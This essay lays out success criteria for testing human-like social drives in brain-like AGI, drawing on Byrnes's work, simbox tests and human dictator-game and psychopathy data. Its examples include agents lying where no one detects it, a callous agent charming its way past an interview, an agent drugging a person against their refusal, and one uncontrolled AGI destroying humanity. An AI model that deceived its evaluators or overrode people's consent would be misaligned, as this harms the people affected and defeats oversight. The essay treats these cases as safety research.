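# Success criteria for a tested specification of human-like social instincts in AGI

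## What is being specified, and what it means for it to pass a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work people can do, including projects that run for years without supervision. Brain-like AGI is AGI that learns using algorithms like the human brain's. Its designers would have to decide what it finds rewarding. One proposal is to give it an edited version of the inborn social drives that help make people compassionate and willing to follow norms. A social-instinct specification is a description of such drives that is precise enough to turn into code.

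The proposal's main advocate is Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) argues that if people can bring about a good future, then AGIs that are human-like enough probably can too, and if people can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. The argument depends on what counts as "enough", so someone has to say how closely the agents must resemble people, or whether resemblance is the right requirement at all.

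The proposal does not cover large language models, the systems most people mean by AI in 2026. Byrnes thinks they get most of their ability from imitating human text, and he treats their safety as a separate problem. But many researchers expect these models to reach general intelligence. An essay in the magazine Asterisk concedes that if those researchers are right, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

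### The learning part and the steering part

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than nine tenths of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Its outputs are noise early in life and become useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genes. It runs reflexes and sends the Learning Subsystem signals about what is good and bad. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, compares a person with a squirrel. Their cortices are roughly similar learners, but they learn different things because the person's Steering Subsystem rewards social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

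Computer scientists call this arrangement reinforcement learning. An agent acts, a reward function scores what happens, and the agent learns to do more of what scores well. In the model-based form, which Byrnes thinks the brain uses, the agent also builds a model of the world and plans with it. The brain keeps learning for life, and a brain-like AGI would do the same. Innate drives (pain is bad, eating when hungry is good) are the brain's reward function.

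The source code of a brain-like AGI would have a slot for a reward function, and Byrnes stresses in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that programmers can put anything they like there. But they can't leave it blank. MuZero, a game-playing program, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. Small changes to the reward function can also have large effects. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, another game-playing program. If its scores for winning and losing were swapped, the same training would make it superb at losing. Byrnes expects the wrong reward function in a powerful agent to produce callous indifference to whether people live or die. In his view, intelligence alone won't make the agent kind, since some sociopaths understand the world perfectly well but lack the usual social instincts.

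A rule such as "reward the agent when a friend is happy" can't be written directly, because the learning part invents its own unlabeled concepts and the steering part cannot identify which pattern of activity stands for "friend". Fear of spiders illustrates Byrnes's solution. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that one is hiding behind the sofa. A small learned predictor learns which thoughts tend to come just before the detector fires. Since thoughts about a hidden spider overlap with thoughts about a visible one, the predictor begins to set off the alarm for both. Byrnes suggests that news of an absent friend's misery can produce a real, negative reward signal in the same way.

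### Four social drives

Byrnes attributes much of human social life to one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether your brain classes the other person as friend or enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend feels good and unpleasant to believe that a friend feels bad, as when someone winces on hearing that an old friend abroad has broken a leg. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend's feelings are about oneself. For example, somebody important makes a baffling remark, and an hour later the listener, now alone, realizes it was a compliment and only then feels pleased. With enemies, the signs are reversed. Schadenfreude Reward is the slight pleasure someone feels when a disliked colleague botches a presentation,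 and Provocation Reward makes it fun to needle that colleague until they snap.

In rough form, each reward is a product:

reward ≈ strength of the drive × importance of the other person × friend-or-enemy setting × how good that person seems to feel

The second factor, in Byrnes's account, tracks the jolt of bodily arousal that comes with noticing the person. The third is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Multiplying the factors is a simplification. Under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes guesses that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of cells that suppress each other, much as the cells for hunger and fullness do, so switching between them would change the character of the reaction as well as its sign.

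For an AGI, Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and, if possible, leave out the two hostile drives. The two he would keep can conflict. Sympathy Reward mainly produces a consequentialist desire, meaning a desire about how the world turns out, in this case with more pleasure and less suffering. A powerful agent guided only by that desire might strap everyone to a heroin drip. Approval Reward also produces desires about how one acts and what kind of agent one is, such as pride in being honest or in respecting other people's wishes. Byrnes gives the example of slipping a magical antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes. Sympathy Reward makes this tempting, but Approval Reward usually outweighs the temptation.

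*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists three requirements for turning the two drives into code. First, the agent needs concepts of human emotions that the reward code can read. Either the agent has similar emotions itself, or programmers let it watch a lot of video and then search its world model for the right concepts. Byrnes leans towards the second option. Second, the agent has to apply those concepts to people, which requires code that directs its attention to faces and voices. Third, the resulting thoughts have to trigger reward. Video can provide occasions for sympathy, but approval requires someone who reacts to the agent. A full working model of human emotions and moods would help with all of this, but nobody has one yet.

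### From drives to adult motives

Byrnes summarizes the approach as appropriate social instincts plus appropriate life experience, which together give an AGI prosocial goals and values. Experience alone is not enough, since people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in affectionate homes and some of these cases ended in terrible injuries. Life experience still matters, because people share social instincts but form different ideas of a good life when raised in very different cultures.

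The way desires form links the two terms. A concept that was active just before a reward starts to seem attractive in itself, and it stays attractive only as long as it keeps predicting reward. A child praised for sharing may come to want to share, but that desire will fade if sharing with other children doesn't turn out to be rewarding. Programmers would choose a brain-like AGI's training environment, but the AGI would never stop learning, so its life experience would also include the world it lived in after training, which they would not choose.

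How much innate drives and upbringing each contribute is a factual question. Byrnes explains personality differences between adults in the same culture first by the strength of their innate drives and only then by their childhoods, mainly because of research on heritability. If that is right, the numbers that set the strength of the drives in a specification matter at least as much as the upbringing.

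### Running the test

To test a specification, programmers could write its drives into the reward function of a learning agent. They would then put many copies of the agent, each with an untrained learning system, into a simulated world full of other agents whose feelings the copies can notice and affect. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell calls a closed world of this kind a simbox. Some copies would grow up with plenty of food and kind company, and others among cheats or nearly alone.

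The programmers also vary the specification's own settings, above all the strengths of the drives. Byrnes argues that a good setting for Sympathy Reward exists. Near zero it does nothing, and at extreme strength it overrides every other motive, so somewhere in between it should be useful without taking over. The argument is loose and doesn't establish where that range lies or how wide it is, but trying many strengths is one way to look for it.

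Once the copies are adults, the programmers put them in situations where helping would disadvantage them or cheating would benefit them, and record what they do. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because it applies only when something detects the lie. A simulation has an advantage over the real world here, because testers who can read its entire state can also count lies that no one inside it noticed, provided they can tell what the liar believed. Byrnes still doubts that sandbox testing alone would be sufficient evidence of safety.

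### What counts as passing

A success criterion determines whether the records from a test count as a pass or a fail. It needs a measure, such as the share of opportunities in which an agent gives something up to help another, and a reference to compare the score with, either people or a fixed number. It also needs a threshold for how close to the reference, or how far above it, the score must be, and a set of conditions in which the result must hold. "More generous than people" is incomplete as a criterion because it doesn't specify which people, how much more generous, or whether anyone is watching.

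Let M(agent, condition) be the prosociality score of one agent in one condition, on a scale from 0 to 100. For a given condition *c*, the scores of all the simulated agents form a distribution S(*c*), and the scores of people in a comparable situation form a distribution H(*c*). The three standards are then:

- The Matching standard: in every tested condition, S(*c*) has nearly the same centre and spread as H(*c*), low scorers included.
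- The Improvement standard: in every tested condition, the median of S(*c*) exceeds the median of H(*c*) by a margin that the testers fix beforehand.
- The Robustness standard: M(agent, condition) stays above a fixed floor for every agent, in every tested condition of power, ability and secrecy.

The matching criterion is appealing because what people know about people would then carry over to the agents. The improvement criterion follows naturally from the wish to leave out hostile drives. The robustness criterion focuses on the conditions agents face instead of comparing them with people. These conditions include power asymmetries, in which one agent can decide what happens to others who cannot resist or punish it (Cannell's proposal ends with such a test), and capability gains, in which an agent comes to know, plan or do more than it could when its motives formed.

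A specification can meet any one of the standards and fail the other two. The invented numbers below illustrate this, with a required margin of 10 points for Improvement and a floor of 40 for Robustness. They pool all conditions for brevity, and we assume that specification A tracks people in each condition separately.

| Population | Median score | Middle half of scores | Lowest score of any agent in any condition | Standard met |
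|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 45–75 | 0 | (reference) |
| Specification A | 60 | 45–75 | 0 | Matching |
| Specification B | 80 | 70–90 | 5 | Improvement |
| Specification C | 60 | 55–65 | 50 | Robustness |

On average, the agents of specification C are no kinder than people, and they are unusually similar to one another. They are also the only population in the table with no dreadful results.

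### A correct theory or a safe machine

"Success" can mean that Byrnes has correctly explained human instincts, or that an AGI built to the specification would be safe. A theory that is right about people in every detail, including their spite, might make a poor blueprint for that very reason. Byrnes warns against slavish copying because human instincts include bloodlust and status-seeking, and because an AGI would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture, at human speed. A mistaken theory of people could also conceivably yield safe motives. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that such motives need not be especially human-like, as long as they produce safe behaviour on every input that gives the AI a chance to go rogue.

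The Matching standard provides evidence mostly about the first meaning, but that evidence is weaker than it looks because quite different sets of drives might produce the same spread of adult behaviour. The Robustness standard provides evidence about the second meaning.

Scientifically, the theory is young. Asterisk's essay cites work by Fei Chen and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2023, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types sit in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where evolution would have had to put a detailed built-in teacher. The finding favours the general division into learner and teacher, but it does not show that the four drives exist, and the essay describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". To Byrnes's knowledge, no one has yet identified the proposed friend and enemy cells. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda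 Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think the cortex comes with specialised innate modules, and Byrnes expects them to reject the more basic claim that it learns from scratch.

### The programme in 2026

So far the programme consists of theory. Byrnes spent 2025 moving from neuroscience to its use in AI safety (*My AGI safety research*, 2025). Byrnes then published a revised edition of the introductory series in January 2026 and a third version of the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still subtitled "a sketch", in May. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* followed in July, after four months of work on applying the ideas to AGI. It reports no simulated test, and Byrnes calls it "very very far short" of a fleshed-out plan with a list of assumptions and a test protocol for each. Byrnes published six more posts by the end of August, none with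 social drives in its title.

In the scenario Byrnes plans for, one group already has a powerful and ruthless brain-like AGI, and others will have their own within two years at most, quite possibly within months. That leaves little time to fill the gap. Byrnes also assumes that such systems need very little computing power, so training runs are quick. If so, both careful and careless groups could run large numbers of simulated childhoods.

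The next project Byrnes has in mind is to go through the large literature on human personality and work out how innate drives of different strengths produce such different adults. Byrnes thinks some of these adults are helping with the problem of AGI and others are making it worse.

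## Reproducing the range of human dispositions, flaws included

Under the Matching standard, a specification passes only if some of its agents turn out badly, because the human population includes misers, bullies and a few people who feel nothing when others suffer. This is an odd requirement for a safety test, and the two arguments for it depend on what exactly has to match. The scientific argument is that a correct theory of human drives should reproduce their bad effects too. The other is that an AGI within the human range would be predictable.

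### Averages, distributions and responses

The loosest version requires the agents' mean score to be close to people's mean score in each condition *c*. The stricter Matching standard compares the whole distributions S(*c*) and H(*c*), including the low scorers. An even stricter version would follow each individual from one condition to another.

Two groups can have identical distributions of giving in each condition and still be made up of different kinds of people. For example, half of each group might give money away when watched, and half when unwatched. In the first group, the same people give both times, so the group consists of generous people and stingy people. In the second, everyone who gives in public keeps the money in private, and vice versa, so each person's generosity depends entirely on the audience. To tell the groups apart, testers have to record how much each agent's score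 changes between conditions, M(agent, *c*′) − M(agent, *c*), and compare the spread of those changes with the spread in people.

Statisticians have several ways to measure how far apart two distributions are. An easy one to picture is the earth mover's distance, which is the average number of points by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With equal numbers of agents and people, line up each group from lowest score to highest, pair them off and average the gaps:

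distance = (|s₁ − h₁| + |s₂ − h₂| + … + |sₙ − hₙ|) / n

Here s₁ is the lowest score among the agents, h₁ is the lowest among the people, and the remaining scores are numbered in increasing order. Identical distributions have a distance of zero. Two random groups of people would differ a little, so a reasonable threshold is the usual distance between two such groups.

### The human target

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives money to one player, who decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study of more than a hundred published experiments, players gave away an average of about 28% of the money. About 36% of players gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

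A population of identical agents that each gave 28% would match the human average. But its earth mover's distance from the human players would be more than 17 percentage points, even if every human who didn't give 0%, 50% or 100% gave exactly 28%.

These figures hold up fairly well. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one reanalysis, by Zhang and Ortmann (2014), which confirmed Engel's results with one important exception. Engel had found that also letting players take money from the other person had no significant effect. Zhang and Ortmann found that players give substantially less when they have that option.

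Other changes to the set-up also shift the distribution. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues used double-blind procedures, so that not even the experimenter knew who had given what, and giving fell by about half. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let players identify the recipient and learn something about them, the average gift rose to 52%, and about 40% of players gave more than half. Agents that gave 28% on average in all of these settings would fail the test.

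The target also depends on whose behaviour testers copy. *Social preferences across different populations* describes field experiments in which people with more exposure to markets made higher offers. *Social complexity and personality*, an account of research on 55 nations, reports that personality traits vary more in more complex societies. The researchers did not find the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists often treat as universal, among the Tsimane of Bolivia. They attribute this to the greater variety of niches in complex societies. If they are right, agents with perfectly copied drives could vary too little because their simulated world had too few ways to make a living, and testers might wrongly blame the drives.

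The closest human figure for the bottom of the range is the prevalence of psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes deceit, shallow feeling and a lack of remorse. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%. The estimate was only 1.2% with the PCL-R, an interview-based checklist that many psychologists regard as the gold standard. PCL-R scores run from 0 to 40, and the usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30.

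Neither number is a firm target. One PCL-R sample consisted of 203 American managers and executives, and another of 224 Canadian men without antisocial or borderline personality disorder. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites earlier figures of 6%, 12% and 21% for particular studies and groups. Sanz-García and colleagues think the evidence favours treating psychopathy as a matter of degree. If so, any percentage depends on the chosen cutoff.

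The earth mover's distance also barely reflects differences at the low end of the distribution. Suppose 1% of people are callous but 2% of the agents are, and the extra 1% score 0 where their human counterparts score 60. The distance is only 0.6 points, even though callousness is twice as common among the agents as among people. Testers who care about the worst agents have to compare the low end separately.

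### Why a pleasant model might be a wrong one

If simulated agents never gloat or chase status in situations where people would, the model may have the wrong mechanism. Its agents might be kind for reasons unrelated to why people are kind. Designers then couldn't use what they know about people to guess when that kindness would fail.

Some missing flaws count against the model more than others. In Byrnes's theory, status-seeking comes from Approval Reward, as do pride and norm-following. If simulated agents had Approval Reward and lived among others who judged them, but never cared what anyone thought of them, something would be wrong with the theory or its implementation.

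Missing spite is weaker evidence. If Byrnes is right about the separate friend and enemy cells, an agent might lack spite only because one group was inactive. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that sympathy involves briefly simulating what the other person feels, and that leaving out any major emotion might disrupt it. An AGI might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training, unless programmers find a workaround.

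Reproducing the full range of human dispositions would also take more than the four drives. Byrnes believes separate circuits underlie play, loneliness, love, lust and the drive to feel feared, among others, and sees basically no use for them in making AGI safe. But some human cruelty presumably comes from enjoying other people's fear, and agents without that drive would lack that kind of cruelty. A fair test of the theory would therefore need a fuller specification than anyone would want to build into an AGI.

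A successful match also proves less if testers can tune every drive until the agents' gifts resemble those in Engel's data, because it may show only that the model has enough adjustable settings to fit the data. It would be more convincing to fit the settings to the standard dictator game and then, without changing them, predict how much giving falls when nobody can know who gave what.

### Personality as a matter of settings

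Byrnes's planned work on personality is about where those dials should be. He compares the genes' adjustable parameters to an AGI's source code and adult dispositions to the trained model, and he wants a detailed account of how the parameters lead to the dispositions.

Such an account of social instincts doesn't exist yet. With one, testers could vary the strength of each instinct across simulated agents as it varies across people, then check whether the agents developed into the same kinds of adults, in similar proportions. Callous adults, for instance, should mostly be the agents given the weakest sympathy.

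Drives may vary in more than strength. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a psychology blog series, treats drives as control systems, like thermostats. Some stay close to their target and others allow more drift. They also differ in gain, meaning how hard they correct an error. A low-gain system takes longer to reach its target, while a high-gain system gets there fast and may overshoot, so of two people with the same target, one could seem to underreact and the other to overreact. Byrnes likes the subject but, in *My AGI safety research*, is unimpressed by the blog's handling of the details. If the general idea is right, though, each drive has several settings, which makes the human data easier to fit, so we learn less from a good fit.

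Circularity is also a risk. The drives are still hypothetical, so researchers would have to infer their strengths from personality data, which the strengths are supposed to explain. Researchers could reduce this problem by fitting the strengths to some traits and using the fitted strengths to predict other traits.

Byrnes wants an AGI that sincerely seeks the truth instead of telling people what they want to hear, and that respects other people's preferences instead of overriding them. He doesn't want to reproduce every kind of person, but some people do have these traits. If programmers knew how the whole range of adults comes about, they could look for the settings that produce people with these traits and use only those settings.

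### Would a human-like AGI be a predictable one?

Byrnes describes two kinds of argument for trusting an AGI with social instincts. In the "easy & reliable" kind, the AGI is inside the human distribution in every respect, so everything we observe about people also applies to it. In the "hard & fraught" kind, designers first work out exactly how innate drives combine with life experience to produce moral intuitions, which Byrnes says would fill a whole textbook that nobody has written. They then use that knowledge to design an AGI whose character they like.

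The Matching standard is attractive because it seems to offer the easy argument. As an argument for safety, it needs three premises:

1. The AGI is inside the human range in every respect.
2. What we know about people applies to anything inside that range, in the situations the AGI will face.
3. People behave acceptably in those situations.

Byrnes is almost certain that an AGI will be far outside the human range in at least some respects. Its body and upbringing will differ from a human's, and neuroscientists are unlikely to reverse-engineer the social circuits completely. Byrnes suggests that a more realistic hope is to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social intuitions and behaviour. An AGI could also have ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human brain, though Byrnes doesn't know whether that would change its motives.

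Speed is another difference. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might run a thousand times faster than a brain. At that speed, it could have twenty years of experience in about a week, and a ten-second wait for a person's answer would be equivalent to nearly three hours for a human.

Testing can't establish that an AGI is human-like in every respect, because testers measure only some of them. The AGI could also be within the human range on every trait they measured and still be unlike anyone who has ever lived. For example, it might be as fearless as the most fearless person and as patient as the most patient.

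Even a perfect copy of a human mind would be hard to predict in situations that no human has been in. People have never been able to duplicate themselves, and they have few ways to rewrite their own motives. Byrnes expects AGIs to have more ways to rewrite theirs, since code is easier to manipulate than brains. Byrnes's biggest concern about the approach, described in *My AGI safety research*, is that human social instincts may have the desired effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society, with some balance of power. These conditions might have to last for as long as the agent runs.

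Many people also behave badly in ordinary situations. Byrnes thinks the approach could work in principle because at least a few humans turn out wise and kind, which shows that human drives can produce such people. But that doesn't justify training one agent from a specification that met the Matching standard and putting it in charge, which would be roughly like giving great power to a person picked at random.

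Experiments on matching the human range could still help with the hard argument. If a theory correctly predicted which settings and childhoods produce which adults, including bad ones, designers would have some of the knowledge that belongs in the unwritten textbook and could use it to avoid producing bad adults.

### One callous agent in a hundred

Suppose a specification matches people well, and 1% of its agents turn out callous, which is close to the prevalence of psychopathy estimated with the PCL-R. If programmers train 100 agents independently, the chance that at least one is callous is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they instead train one agent and make 100 copies, there is a 99% chance that none is callous and a 1% chance that they all are.

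The table gives the same calculation for the two psychopathy estimates.

| Chance that a trained agent is callous | At least one callous among 10 independent agents | At least one callous among 100 independent agents | All callous, if programmers copy one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 1% |
| 1.2% | 11% | 70% | 1.2% |
| 4.5% | 37% | 99% | 4.5% |

With a 1% rate, training 100 agents independently and copying one trained agent 100 times both produce an average of one callous agent per hundred. Which method is safer depends on how much harm one callous agent can do. If the other 99 can restrain it, as people usually manage to restrain a callous neighbour, independent training is safer, because 100 copies of a callous agent would have no decent agents among them to stop the rest. But some safety researchers think that one uncontrolled AGI could destroy humanity even if others were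 trying to help. Byrnes finds this plausible and hopes it is false. If it is true, and a callous agent would be that kind of AGI, copying is much safer, because the risk of catastrophe is 1% instead of 63%.

Real projects would probably produce agents that are neither fully independent nor identical. Agents trained with the same reward function in the same simulated childhood would share some of their faults. Copies would start out identical but might diverge as they continued learning.

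Programmers could also examine an agent before copying it, and discard it if it seemed callous. They would then be relying on their ability to choose a good agent rather than on the human-like mix, and choosing may be difficult. In the 1940s the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described psychopaths as remorseless but superficially charming and outwardly normal, as Sanz-García and colleagues recount. A callous agent with similar charm might do well in an interview.

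Byrnes expects that once AGIs are in use, competition will create pressure to replace joyous, generous ones with selfish and ruthlessly competitive ones. Even if the AGIs' dispositions matched the human range when they left the simulation, they might not match it for long.

### The Moral Turing Test

Philosophers have discussed a related standard since 2000, when Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described a Moral Turing Test in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. In Alan Turing's test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if judges can't identify it more often than chance. The test can therefore be used without agreeing on which ethical standards are correct.

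One weakness of a test based on conversation is that a psychopath could pass it by saying the right things. Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered a version based on actions, in which judges would read descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, with identifying details removed. But they noticed that a judge might recognize the machine because it consistently behaved better than a person would, and it would then fail for being too good. They therefore suggested a comparative test, in which judges decide whether one of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if they don't choose it.

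Something like this has since happened with written moral judgments. Aharoni et al. (2024) showed moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to a representative sample of 299 American adults. Not knowing the source, participants rated the model's reasoning as better on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the source, they did better than chance, possibly because the model's answers seemed too good. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the original one. This is a good reason to prefer the comparative test, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act, since participants judged only what it wrote.

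The objection also applies to the Matching standard. A specification whose agents were all as kind as the kindest 10% of people would fail it, as would one whose agents were all unusually cruel, because the distance measure counts a gap in either direction as an error. That is correct for testing whether the theory describes people, but perverse for deciding whether to build the AGI.

The Moral Turing Test also leaves out variation among the machines, which the Matching standard includes. Its judge compares one machine with one person, so a thousand copies of one ordinary person might pass every comparison, even though no human population is that uniform.

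*Passing the Moral Turing Test*, a 2020 conference paper, comes closer to Byrnes's programme. It proposes using principles from reinforcement learning to study human moral thinking, then using the results to design machines that can pass the test. In its example, an agent in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment of squares, learns to trade off making money against dealing fairly.

Other philosophers doubt that any test of behaviour is enough. In *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), Arnold and Scheutz call for verification instead. They argue that designers should make the system transparent and have it explicitly represent the norms behind its decisions. Einar Duenger Bohn defended a purely behavioural test in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024). Diane Proudfoot replied that behaviour alone is a poor test of moral agency, and Bohn defended his view again in 2025.

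The verification that Arnold and Scheutz want would be hard to get for brain-like AGI, because the agent's learned concepts come without labels. Programmers could inspect every line of the code for Sympathy Reward and still not know what a particular agent had learned to care about. To find out, they would need both ways to read the trained system's motives and tests of its behavior.

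## Being kinder than typical people

An AGI that only has to match people can turn out to be a bully. The Improvement standard is stricter, though its mildest version requires only a higher median kindness than people have. Someone who wants a kinder-than-human AGI may want one of the stronger versions, which are harder to reach and measure.

### Four versions of the standard

With S(*c*) for the agents' scores and H(*c*) for people's scores in condition *c*, the main versions are:

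- A higher average: the median of S(*c*) exceeds the median of H(*c*) by a margin fixed beforehand.
- No callous tail: even the lowest score in S(*c*) is at least as high as, say, the 25th percentile of H(*c*).
- Equality with the most altruistic people: the median of S(*c*) reaches the 99th percentile of H(*c*).
- Beyond any human: every score in S(*c*) is above the highest score in H(*c*).

Agents can be kinder than people on average even if some of them are callous. In the invented example from the first section, specification B met the first version despite one dreadful agent, while specification C met the second version without beating people's median.

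The superhuman version of this criterion often can't be met because some people already get the maximum score. In dictator games, for example, some people give away everything. Giving everything also isn't always the kindest choice, such as when the recipient is richer than the giver. And the highest human score depends on how many people the testers recruit.

Jacob Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) uses the third version as its standard. Cannell calls perfect alignment "a fool's errand" and says the real task is to match "our most altruistic exemplars". He also says "superhuman alignment" should be achievable. He reasons that deep learning took loose inspiration from the brain and is becoming superhuman in ability, so loose inspiration from human altruism could likewise lead to superhuman alignment.

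The analogy is weak because programs became superhuman at chess and Go partly because a computer can determine who won. Cannell's altruism scores would come from panels of human judges, and later from narrow AI systems trained to predict the judges' ratings. Judges can probably recognise an agent that is as good as the best people they know, but beyond that they may have trouble telling a better agent from a more impressive one. Another of Cannell's measures doesn't rely on the judges. When a simulation ends, testers copy out all the other agents, living or dead, and let them choose which of several finished worlds to be resurrected into.

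Any of these scores should be measured in adult agents. Cannell expects agents to start with a selfish drive for empowerment, meaning influence over their own future, because they need it to learn. In this account, concern for others takes over only by the end of their development, so early scores will fluctuate.

### What the upper end looks like

The psychologist Abigail Marsh studies people who have given a kidney to a stranger. In a 2014 brain-imaging study by Marsh and colleagues, these donors had a larger right amygdala, on average, than the comparison group, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the reverse. Marsh's group later studied how much people would give up for others at different social distances. Most people give up much less for a stranger than for a friend, but the drop was much smaller among the donors.

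If these results hold up, the donors may differ from most people in how far their concern extends. In Byrnes's rough formula for social reward, that could mean a larger value for "importance of the other person" when the other person is a stranger, with the overall strength of sympathy close to normal. This is a guess, because the studies were small and did not test Byrnes's theory. They also selected people for one generous act, which is weak evidence of how the donors behave in the rest of their lives. To use Cannell's benchmark, testers would need scores from such people in many situations.

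### Turning off the hostile drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that programmers could make the friend-or-enemy setting in his formula always positive. Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward would never arise. To make the agent kinder still, programmers could strengthen Sympathy Reward.

Whether programmers can make these changes one at a time depends on how the innate circuits are wired. If Byrnes is right about the separate friend and enemy cells, the hostile reactions should be fairly easy to leave out. But he thinks Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward come from the same innate circuit. If programmers copied that circuit and strengthened it, the AGI would be more compassionate but would also want approval and status more. They could give the two rewards separate strengths, but the code would then have to detect whether someone was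 thinking about the AGI.

Byrnes isn't concerned that an agent without spite would let bullies do as they liked. An agent that cares about the victims and can plan has reason enough to stop a bully, and doesn't need to enjoy it.

He is more concerned that a missing emotion would spoil the agent's brief simulation of what others feel. Suppose a friend is seething at a rival. An agent that has never felt anything like spite might have nothing to simulate this with, so it might misread the friend or feel nothing. If programmers labelled the agent's learned concepts of human emotions, it might not need the emotion itself. An agent could also conceivably have the emotion without finding an enemy's pain rewarding, but nobody knows whether the two can be separated.

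Friend and enemy responses might also be a single system, as they are in some models of social behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives each agent one altruism number. At 1 the agent values other agents' welfare as much as its own, at 0 it ignores them, and at −1 it values harming them as much as its own welfare. Hostility is then negative sympathy, and programmers can remove it by keeping the number above zero.

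But that model assumes an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, whereas people withdraw goodwill from those who cheat them. If the same mechanism grants and withdraws goodwill, an agent whose setting is always "friend" can't withdraw it. It would still be pleased whenever the con artist who robbed it was happy. Byrnes's guess about the cells raises a similar problem. If the two groups suppress each other, removing the enemy cells leaves nothing to suppress the friend cells.

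Programmers don't have to copy the brain's wiring, though. They could let the setting vary between zero and a positive value, so that the agent stopped caring about a cheat's pleasure but never enjoyed a cheat's pain. But the agent would be callous towards anyone it mistook for a cheat.

### When more sympathy makes an agent worse

Sympathy Reward does not depend on whether people agreed to be made happy, so Byrnes worries that it could lead an AGI to put people on a heroin drip without their consent. For the same reason, a dangerous agent can score higher than a decent one if kindness is measured by how other people feel.

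Byrnes's example of the magical antidepressant shows how this happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent can do someone a favour, which takes 5 units of effort and gives the person 20 units of pleasure. It can also slip the drug to someone who has refused it, which gives that person 40 units of pleasure but loses the agent 30 units of pride. The agent multiplies the other person's pleasure by the strength of its sympathy, subtracts its own effort or lost pride, and acts if the result is positive.

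| Strength of sympathy | Does the favour? | Drugs the person? | Total pleasure delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (weak) | No (2 − 5) | No (4 − 30) | 0 |
| 0.5 (middling) | Yes (10 − 5) | No (20 − 30) | 20 |
| 2 (extreme) | Yes (40 − 5) | Yes (80 − 30) | 60 |

Any strength between 0.25 and 0.75 gives the behaviour most people would want. The extreme agent produces three times as much pleasure as the middling one, so a test that counted only pleasure would rank it best of the three.

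The useful range also depends on what the agent can do. If the middling agent invents a drug that gives 400 points of pleasure, it weighs a gain of 200 against a loss of 30 and uses the drug. To prevent this, programmers would have to set the strength below 0.075, but at that level the agent no longer does favours, so no good setting is left.

This result depends on the agent adding up its motives. If it instead treats a refusal as ruling the option out, the size of the gain doesn't matter. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how firmly pride would restrain the agent.

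Strengthening the whole friendly circuit would have a different effect, because sympathy and pride would grow together. If both doubled in the middling agent, drugging the person would gain the agent 40 and lose it 60, so it would still refuse. The danger would then be the agent's stronger desire for approval.

Even a middling agent might slowly reach the same outcome. Byrnes presents this worry as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist imagines an AGI that wants everyone in bliss but also wants to follow society's norms. It never breaks a norm, but over the years its actions shift the norms towards bliss. The optimist answers that an agent with foresight would notice the pattern and object to it, because it also cares about norms. The optimist adds that ordinary people feel sympathy and don't force others into pleasure machines. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't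 hopeless in principle but could still occur in practice.

Another approach is to change what the agent promotes. Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which an agent steers the world in the direction others would steer it if they could. Forced bliss fails by that definition. Since other people's goals are hard to know, Cannell suggests that the agent could promote their empowerment, which would help them with nearly any goal. This also counts against forced bliss, because a person strapped to a drip has almost no empowerment.

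Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, defines kindness as maximizing another person's reward, and counts autonomy and freedom as part of what people find rewarding. Hewson reports no experiment and admits that the proposed algorithm is much cruder than the definition. The algorithm assumes that the other person wants whatever the AI wants, and it accounts only for the person the AI is talking to, even though that person might ask it to harm someone else.

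Whatever the agent promotes, testers can include cases where someone turns down help that would make them happier. An agent that overrides the refusal should lose points, however happy the person is afterwards.

### Guilt and envy in simulated agents

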